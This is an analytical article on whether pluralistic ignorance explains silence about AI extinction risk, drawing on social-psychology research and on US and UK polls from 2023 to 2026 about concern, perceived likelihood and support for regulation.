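# Public opinion on AI risk and misperceived norms: what people and officials believe, and what they think others believe

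## What pluralistic ignorance is and what would show it about AI

Some researchers and campaigners warn of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. They usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Many members of the public tell pollsters that they fear extinction from AI too. Some advocates think this fear has not led to more political action because many people, including officials, keep quiet about it, each believing that the others do not worry. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the advocates are right, people would only need to learn what others already think, but learning this would help less than hoped if something else is preventing action.

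Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, comes close to making this claim. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners react very differently to a speaker who seems ashamed of the worry than to one who remembers that its main elements are "widely supported". Soares, who has talked with a variety of elected officials since mid-2023, reports in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people respond far better to frank talk of superintelligence than to an indirect approach through deepfakes. The campaign group ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024. According to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the aim was to build common knowledge of extinction risk and to get parliamentarians to take a public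 stance. These accounts come from advocates, and a friendly reception in a private meeting does not show what an official thinks her colleagues believe.

### What a person thinks, says and supposes

Suppose a member of parliament believes there is a real chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. This is her private belief, which is what she thinks whether or not she says it. At a hearing on AI, she asks about jobs and deepfakes but doesn't mention extinction. The view she expresses there is her stated opinion, as is any view she gives to a pollster, a colleague or the public. If asked how many of her colleagues share her fear, she would guess one in ten. That guess is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. She uses such guesses to form a perceived norm, which is what she takes to be the usual or approved view in her group.

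Suppose that six in ten of her colleagues share the fear, and that each of them also guesses that only one in ten do. Most of the parliament is then worried, but each worried member believes she is in a small minority.

Nobody can observe private belief directly. Anonymous survey answers are better evidence of it than a speech, but they are still stated opinions, and respondents may have reasons not to answer candidly.

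### From Allport to Princeton

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. Dale Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, stresses that the error must be shared. A single official who misreads her colleagues is not an example of it. The members are also confident in their mistaken view of what the group thinks.

The American social psychologist Floyd Allport described the error in 1924 as an "illusion of universality". He reasoned that people need to know how their peers usually feel and act, but have to infer it from limited evidence that may mislead them. The term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in 1931, in a book Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz. In a survey of college students, Katz had found that most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting racial minorities,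 but believed that most other members did object, and consistently voted to exclude them.

Katz later applied the idea to politicians. In 1938, he and Richard Schanck argued that supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, had tried to suppress straw polls, and that even politicians came to believe that nearly everyone backed the ban. Once pollsters checked, support for the policy collapsed "like a punctured balloon". The Depression and the lost tax revenue from alcohol also counted against the ban, so the episode doesn't show how much the polls themselves freed officials to speak.

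Miller distinguishes two causes of pluralistic ignorance. In a large group, nobody can observe everybody, so people judge by the most visible members, who may be louder or more extreme than the rest. In a small group, people can observe one another, but they hide what they think or feel. A bystander at an accident keeps a calm face so as not to look foolish, sees other calm faces, and concludes that nobody else is alarmed. A confused student keeps her hand down out of embarrassment but assumes that her classmates keep theirs down because they understand. Either cause could apply to AI, since voters learn about each other largely through the media, while members of a parliamentary committee observe one another directly.

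The best-known measurements come from Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who in 1993 published a series of studies of drinking among Princeton undergraduates. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three of these studies to test whether language models can stand in for human participants, and they describe the designs in *HumanStudy-Bench*. In one study, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student felt. They also estimated the range within which half of all students would fall. In another, 242 students rated their friends as well. Some answered about themselves first and some about other people first, which let the researchers check whether question order mattered.

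Both times, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. That cannot be true of a whole student body, because the average of everyone's own comfort is the average student's comfort. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) recounts that the students also rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends and overestimated how much their peers agreed with one another.

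A 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, shows how large such a gap can be. Students picked one of five statements to describe their own view of drinking and one to describe the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose the moderate statement for themselves, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but more than 60% chose one of those two for the campus.

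Prentice and Miller also found that male students' attitudes moved over time towards the position they wrongly ascribed to the average student. In a further study, 94 students gave their views on a ban on beer kegs, and those who thought their view differed from everyone else's were less willing to act on it and felt more alienated. This is the closest parallel in the Princeton work to an official who keeps quiet about AI. But the result is a correlation, and students who already felt like outsiders may have been both more likely to think their views deviant and less likely to join in anything.

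A student may also understate her taste for drunkenness on a researcher's form, which would create a gap between her ratings of herself and "the average student" even if she judged the average student correctly. Any survey that compares people's own worry about AI with their guesses about others' worry could have the same problem.

Schroeder and Prentice point out that the Princeton students misjudged the injunctive norm (what their peers approve of), which is distinct from the descriptive norm (what their peers do). The distinction also applies to AI risk. An official could guess correctly that her colleagues worry about extinction and still believe, perhaps wrongly, that they would disapprove of anyone who voiced that worry on the record.

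### Other reasons for the same silence

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating in public a view one does not hold in private, because of social pressure. It often accompanies pluralistic ignorance and feeds it, since insincere statements mislead the people who hear them. But it can also exist without any misjudgement. A dictator's subjects may know that their neighbours hate him and still cheer because they fear the police. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, treat a mismatch between private and public views as necessary but not sufficient for pluralistic ignorance: people must also misread a norm of the group. If a member of parliament avoids discussing AI risk because her party leadership has told her to, she may learn nothing new from a survey of her colleagues' fears.

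Projection has the opposite effect on a worried person. It means assuming that others share one's own view, and so overestimating agreement. Psychologists also call it the false consensus effect. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked 504 Stanford undergraduates to make choices, such as whether they would wear a sandwich board if asked, and to estimate how many of their peers would choose the same. Whichever option students chose, they thought it was more common than did the students who chose the other. An official who projects her fear of AI would overestimate how many others share it.

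A group can still show both projection and pluralistic ignorance, because they are measured differently. Suppose the five members of a committee rate their worry about extinction from 0 to 10, and the ratings are 4, 6, 8, 8 and 9, an average of 7. In the same order, they guess that the committee's average is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The more worried members tend to guess higher, and this correlation indicates projection. The guesses also average only 4, three points below the actual average, which indicates pluralistic ignorance. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a page on student surveys of the campus, describes the same comparison of averages and adds that the sample has to represent the group. A poll of whoever attends a briefing on AI risk would not meet that condition.

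People may also stay silent because they don't know enough about an issue to worry about it. Some advocates of action on extinction risk think this plain ignorance is the main problem. In its report on its work in 2025, ControlAI (2026) describes most decision-makers and most of the public as "still in the dark". *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and gives this as the main reason they are not worried. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, there is no hidden majority of worried policymakers at the top, and officials need a briefing on AI before anyone tells them what their colleagues think. ControlAI's strategy can address both ignorance and pluralistic ignorance, since a campaigner can first inform officials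 and then make the informed ones visible to each other. But the two are still competing explanations of why an official is silent today.

Pluralistic ignorance is hardest to distinguish from a lack of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose all five committee members are worried, and each correctly guesses that the other four are too. None of them is then in pluralistic ignorance, but each may still doubt that the others have guessed correctly and so expect them to stay quiet. She may then stay quiet herself if her threshold (the share of others she must believe agree, or see speaking, before she speaks) is high. A confidential letter with survey results would correct mistaken guesses but wouldn't solve this problem. Reading the results aloud with everyone present could do both. Public declarations, such as the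 statement on extinction risk that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023, can work in a similar way.

### Four tests for the claim about AI

Four things have to be true before pluralistic ignorance explains silence about extinction from AI, and they set the order of what follows.

Pluralistic ignorance about AI risk requires that concern be widespread in private. Katz's explanation of the fraternity votes worked because those in favour were the majority. If they had been few, their silence would have needed no special explanation. Polls of voters cannot replace evidence about officials, because voters may be worried when members of parliament are not.

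Pluralistic ignorance about AI would require people to underestimate how concerned others are. To show this, researchers have to ask respondents both how concerned they are and how concerned they think others are, then compare the guesses with the actual answers. They shouldn't assume they will find a gap, because Miller notes that people in the aggregate are generally very good at estimating how common a belief is. When people do err, they can err in either direction. A 1972 study by Korte found that students at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were. Korte attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and faculty. If people who warn about AI are more vocal than those who are unconcerned, the public could just as well overestimate concern about it.

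To show pluralistic ignorance, a study must also show that the underestimate keeps people quiet. According to Miller, the typical study links pluralistic ignorance to some important behaviour but does not always provide evidence for the link. An official might misjudge her colleagues' views but stay silent for an unrelated reason, perhaps because no voter has ever raised the matter with her. Some politicians do speak publicly. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects remarks by politicians, one of whom opened a discussion by hoping for policies against "potential doomsday scenarios".

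Correcting the underestimate must change what people do. Princeton research on drinking offers some encouragement. Schroeder and Prentice found that first-year students who had discussed the misperception in groups reported drinking less four to six months later than students who had discussed responsible personal decisions. Getting people to talk may be harder than getting them to drink less. Miller describes a 2005 experiment in which Chernoff and Davison corrected students' ideas about how much sexual risk their peers took. Afterwards men reported more condom use and women fewer partners, but neither reported more conversations about safe sex, although the students had set themselves that goal too. Miller's explanation is that having an uncomfortable conversation is a harder goal to act on than the other two. He also says that someone who learns that most people agree with her about climate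 change may still dread the few who don't. An official thinking of mentioning extinction in a speech would likewise have to consider the few who disagree.

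## How many people say they fear AI could end humanity

Pollsters have asked Americans many times whether they fear that AI could end humanity. In 2026, the share who said they did ranged from about a quarter to three quarters, depending mainly on how much fear respondents had to express for pollsters to count them as worried.

### The YouGov series

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about extinction since 2023. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November, the total was 43%, and the share not at all concerned had risen from 17% to 23%.

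YouGov (2025) found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could end humanity in March 2025, and 43% in late June. The June poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so the drop from 46% in April 2023 could be due to chance. Over these two years, about four in ten Americans said they were concerned, with no clear trend. Fewer than one in five were very concerned in any poll for which YouGov gives the breakdown.

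The pattern changed in 2026, at least among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. If moderates fall between the two groups, the national figure is probably close to half, which would be the highest in the series.

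Much of the rise may be recent. In March 2026, YouGov asked a broader question and found that 41% of people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Anyone who fears this from AI should logically fear it from a technology, so concern about AI should have been at most 41% at that point. But survey respondents aren't that consistent, and the word "AI" may bring to mind dangers that "technology" does not.

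YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights them to match the adult population. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of surveys for the research publication Our World in Data, excludes such polls because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. A bias of this kind would affect the level of YouGov's figures more than their trend if it stayed about the same from year to year.

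### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, after industry figures had publicly warned of its dangers. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the sum of these three groups.

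In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These answers are second-order beliefs about company heads, so they don't show how worried Americans think other Americans are.

In a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, so the objection to opt-in panels doesn't apply. But the question combines "could" with "potentially", and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think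 very unlikely. Roser therefore overstates the result when he treats the 73% as the share who believe there is such a risk.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a broader fear than extinction. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts the share who thought the pace about right at 27%. The 64% often appears beside the 73% from Quinnipiac, but it doesn't count people who fear extinction, because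 a question about pace alone doesn't reveal which worry led a respondent to say "too fast". A Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

Two further polls used stricter measures, counting people who saw human extinction from AI as a high risk or as likely. On 9–13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about possible consequences of the growth of AI for ABC News and the *Washington Post*. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Earlier, between 29 May and 3 June, the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought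 AI was likely to cause human extinction.

The totals in these polls are far apart, but the stronger answers are much closer together.

| Where reported, and when in 2026 | Stronger answers only | With milder answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June | 27% think extinction likely | |
| ABC News, October | 33% see a high risk | |
| The Express Tribune, September | 37% see a significant risk or near certainty | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
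| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 38% are very concerned | 73% are very or somewhat concerned |

Roughly a third of Americans choose a strong answer when a pollster offers one, and about another third choose a milder one when that is available. The polls agree less closely than these figures suggest, because "likely", "high risk" and "very concerned" don't mean the same thing. Still, advocates can say that most Americans fear extinction only if they count the milder answers.

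### Where the surveys agree

Roser compares five recent surveys of randomly selected respondents, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 52% were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. The split in the September poll was almost the same, at 53% to 34%.

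The shares depend on which answers a poll offers. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, which left fewer people on either side. In Ipsos's October poll, by contrast, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Far more people called it extremely bad (17%) than extremely good (2%).

General concern about AI and the view that it is advancing too quickly did not rise as the fear of extinction rose among liberals. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). Opinion on the pace of AI also seems stable. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the AP-NORC figure seven months later (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds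 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew's latest reading on concern is from June, however, so it misses the autumn.

Americans also rank extinction below other dangers from AI. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, compared with 33% for extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when respondents could name up to three likely causes of human extinction, 16% included AI and 55% included nuclear war.

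### Does the worry cross party lines?

Advocates often say that concern about AI unites Democrats and Republicans, and in 2023 they had good evidence for this. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of registered voters from that summer in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov ran the survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI, but in YouGov's own series conservatives were also three points ahead of liberals.

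According to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited, until the parties drew level in June 2025 at 50% and 51%. A year later, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. A study by the website Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

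By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, against 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

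Democrats and Republicans also grew further apart in their views on the pace of AI. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. At the end of September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. The two pollsters used different panels and slightly different questions, so the gap may have grown by less than the 17 points these figures suggest, but a change that large is hard to explain by method alone.

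Large numbers of people in both parties still worry about AI. Three in five Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely to see a high risk of extinction, but the balance has since shifted a long way, so the 2023 figures no longer describe voters today.

The cause of the split is less clear, and none of these polls can show who drove it. ABC News notes that Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and partisans often follow their leaders. This could explain why conservatives did not become more worried when liberals did. It explains the rise among liberals less well, unless some of them were reacting against Trump. Pew had also already found Democrats more worried than Republicans in June.

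The split matters for pluralistic ignorance because a perceived norm is a belief about what a particular group thinks. Suppose a Republican member of Congress privately sees a high risk of extinction and guesses that one in ten of her party's voters agree. She would learn from the ABC News figure, about one in four, that she had underestimated them but is still in a minority. She would learn from the Politico poll, which used a milder threshold, that most of Trump's voters are at least moderately worried. A campaigner trying to encourage her could truthfully cite either figure, and the two might affect her quite differently.

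### Age and knowledge

Polls differ on whether younger or older Americans worry more about AI. In a June 2026 survey published by the AI Policy Institute, 73% of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 41% of those under 35. YouGov found a weaker pattern that month, with older adults less likely to think the pace of AI was about right. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. In the ABC News poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Fox News found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour slower development. Older people may have been less excited about AI without being more opposed to it, but these results don't establish that, and none of them is about extinction.

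People who know more about AI seem to take extinction more seriously. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey tested respondents on what AI can already do, then described "superhuman AI", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Among those with high scores, 79% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores.

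Overall, 66% called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI and 23% called it a bad reason. Few people can think that a real prospect of human extinction would be a bad reason to hold back, so some of the 23% probably meant that extinction is too unlikely to count, and others may have misread the scale. The 66% agreed that extinction would be a reason to stop, which doesn't mean that they expect it. They answered after reading a description in which critics "warn of extreme risks".

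Demographics predict little about who worries about AI, so people would be bad at guessing from appearances which of their neighbours do. In the Clearer Thinking study, a regression on demographics explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned.

### What people want done

Americans agree more about safeguards than about the danger. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. About eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

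Opinion on stopping AI development varies much more, and it depends on the alternatives on offer:

- In the Future of Life Institute's poll, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Respondents rated this proposal by itself and did not have to choose it over others.
- In the Politico poll, 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for the sake of its benefits.
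- Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47% chose to slow down.
- In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% preferred.

A pause and a ban are different policies, so these figures are not strictly comparable. But support for a halt was lowest where people could choose a strict but milder policy instead. CBS News similarly summarized its own poll as a wish to slow development but not stop it. An official who hears that two thirds of voters want a pause may reasonably ask what other options the poll offered.

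The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed results on mandatory testing and oversight, from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Voters preferred required review of AI systems to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The pollsters asked about oversight in eight ways, and support was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models.

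That last result is partly due to how the institute described the options. The case for standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option without regulation left all responsibility with users, which few people would choose. Polls from sponsors with no policy to promote also find majority support for regulation, though the size of the majority varies with the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found, in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

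Annenberg also found a wide party gap on this question, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying "too little". The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points on its main safety proposals. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The difference may arise partly because saying the government has done too little means criticising it, which Republicans may be reluctant to do while Trump is president. People can support an off switch without criticising either party. If so, the agreement is real but might not last once one party's leaders adopt a particular bill and the other's oppose it.

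Neither party is widely trusted to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither could do a good job of it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. This could give a politician who speaks up about AI an opportunity, or it could mean that voters won't believe her.

This support for regulation does not show how many people fear extinction. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% told Annenberg that the government had done too little. They may want rules on privacy, deepfakes or data centres.

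### Britain and other countries

On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI causing human extinction was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Their answers are not directly comparable with those of Americans, whom YouGov asked how concerned they were, because someone could think extinction realistic but too distant to worry about, or think it unrealistic and still feel uneasy. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a general rise in worry that September, after a week of warnings about AI.

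*What does the public think about AI?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's review of surveys, concludes that British and American people may be more concerned than optimistic about AI. It describes the evidence as mixed and cautions against generalising to other parts of the world.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Within the United States, however, frequent users are less worried. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all Americans, and 51% of these weekly users expected a positive effect. Heavy AI use in a country may therefore accompany worry without causing it,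 and wealth or press coverage could explain both.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also places the United States among the more pessimistic countries. Most Americans described AI's current effect on society as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

In these comparisons, Gallup and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society or the future in general, not about extinction. Such surveys can show whether voters in other countries like AI, but not how many fear it will kill everyone.

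## What the answers mean when the question changes

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Other surveys have put the share who take extinction from AI seriously at 22% or 7%. These figures come from different years, but answers varied almost as widely within April 2023. That month, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The research organisation Rethink Priorities also surveyed 2,444 US adults that month, and estimated that 22% of the public thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within ten years. In the same survey, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Opinion cannot have moved that far in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

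Pollsters have asked people how concerned they are that AI could cause human extinction, how likely they think that is, and how much they worry about AI from day to day. They have also asked what might cause human extinction, without mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the risk, has used this open question since December 2022.

| Question put to Americans | Early result | Recent result |
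|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about the possibility? | 46% at least somewhat concerned (YouGov, April 2023) | 73% at least somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |
| How likely is it? | 22% at least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 27% likely (Jain, May–June 2026) |
| How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | 28% a fair amount or more (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | 44% a fair amount or more (Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025) |
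| What might cause human extinction? | About 7% name AI (Rethink Priorities, citing the Observatory) | 34% name AI (Existential Risk Observatory) |

Only the last two rows compare answers to the same question over time. Both show a rise.

### Concern and likelihood

Rethink Priorities points out that people asked "how concerned are you about the possibility" of extinction may report how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A woman who puts the chance at one in a hundred may say she is very concerned because everyone would die, even if she doesn't feel anxious. Her neighbour may say he is not very concerned because he thinks extinction is likely but centuries away. A pollster would count only her as worried, although he thinks extinction is far more probable.

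People also readily say they are somewhat concerned. In a poll of 1,000 adults on 7–11 April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion and two thirds about nuclear weapons. AI came fifth, at 46%. Before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. That figure should logically be at least as high as the one for AI, but a named cause is easier to picture.

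YouGov ran this poll partly because people had criticised its earlier one, in which respondents read about AI overtaking human intelligence and about "profound risks to society and humanity" before they reached the question on extinction. This time YouGov dropped the question on intelligence, moved the one that mentioned profound risks to the end, and added the option of saying that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% chose. The share concerned stayed at 46%, so question order had not inflated the figure.

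Likelihood questions are less ambiguous if they include a deadline. In the same YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, in answer to a question with no time limit. Rethink Priorities got 22% when it asked about the next 50 years and 9% when it asked about the next ten. The two polls also used different answer options, and "moderately likely" may sound stronger than "somewhat likely". But Rethink Priorities used the same options for both deadlines in one survey, so the shorter deadline alone more than halved the share.

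In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures. Half of people put the chance below about 15%, the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. A headline could accurately report any of these figures. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who answer with a percentage may not fully understand what it implies, and some who wrote 15% may have meant only that they couldn't rule extinction out.

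Some answers probably reflect no settled view. Android Central reported on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo under a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. When YouGov asked about four months later whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19% said this had already happened and 46% said it was likely to happen eventually, a total of 65%. Since 61% and 65% add up to 126%, either a quarter of Americans changed their minds between the two surveys, or many people tend to agree with whichever prediction a pollster shows them. Rethink Priorities has the same worry about its own surveys, and calls such answers "pseudo-opinions".

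Pollsters can reduce the problem by letting people say they have no view. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI, and that roughly a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

### Worry from day to day

To find out whether people who say they are concerned about AI also actively worry about it, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in April 2023 how much they worried, in their daily lives, about its negative effects on themselves and on society. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, including lost jobs, so the share worrying daily about extinction must have been smaller.

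Worry about AI grew between 2023 and 2025. The share of adults who worried at least a fair amount rose from 28% in April 2023 to 32% that June. By the summer of 2024, when Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults, it was about 40%, including 3% who worried nearly all the time. It reached 44% in early 2025, in a survey of about 5,600 people. That is a large increase in two years, though most adults still worried little.

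Low daily worry is weak evidence that people don't believe in the danger. Few people who think nuclear war is possible dwell on it every day, and Rethink Priorities did not ask how much its respondents worried about anything else. People may also worry on behalf of others. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 55% of the 403 participants in the October 2025 Clearer Thinking study were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

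Everyday worry seems to depend more on ordinary harms than on extinction. In Rethink Priorities' data from April 2023, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry, while believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years had a weaker link with worry. Voters' priorities fit this pattern. In the 2026 poll that Jain describes, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not place AI among their top two issues, and about 2% thought it likely and did.

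### What comes to mind without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list, most probable first, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts those who write "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but not those who write only "technology". In its early surveys, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents counted as aware.

Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 58% climate change. YouGov (2023) had offered Britons a list and let them choose up to three causes, and 17% chose robots or AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. The share choosing AI from a list was therefore about twice the share naming it without one. For climate change, the share was lower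 with the list, at 38%, as one would expect, since YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average while most of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three.

Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why people are more likely to choose AI as a cause of extinction when it appears on a list. They may never have thought of it but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it unprompted but leave it out because it might look silly, and seeing it on a list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. In the second case, people would be censoring themselves on an anonymous form because of a perceived norm, which would give some support to the advocates' account of silence about AI. The survey results fit both explanations equally well.

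The figure of 7% is now out of date. The Existential Risk Observatory later found that 24% of a sample of 300 Americans named AI, and its newest result is 34%. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of about five points, so chance cannot explain the rise. The share of all Americans who would name AI is less certain, because the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and those people may come across AI more than most. When YouGov showed Americans its list in August 2025, only 16% picked AI.

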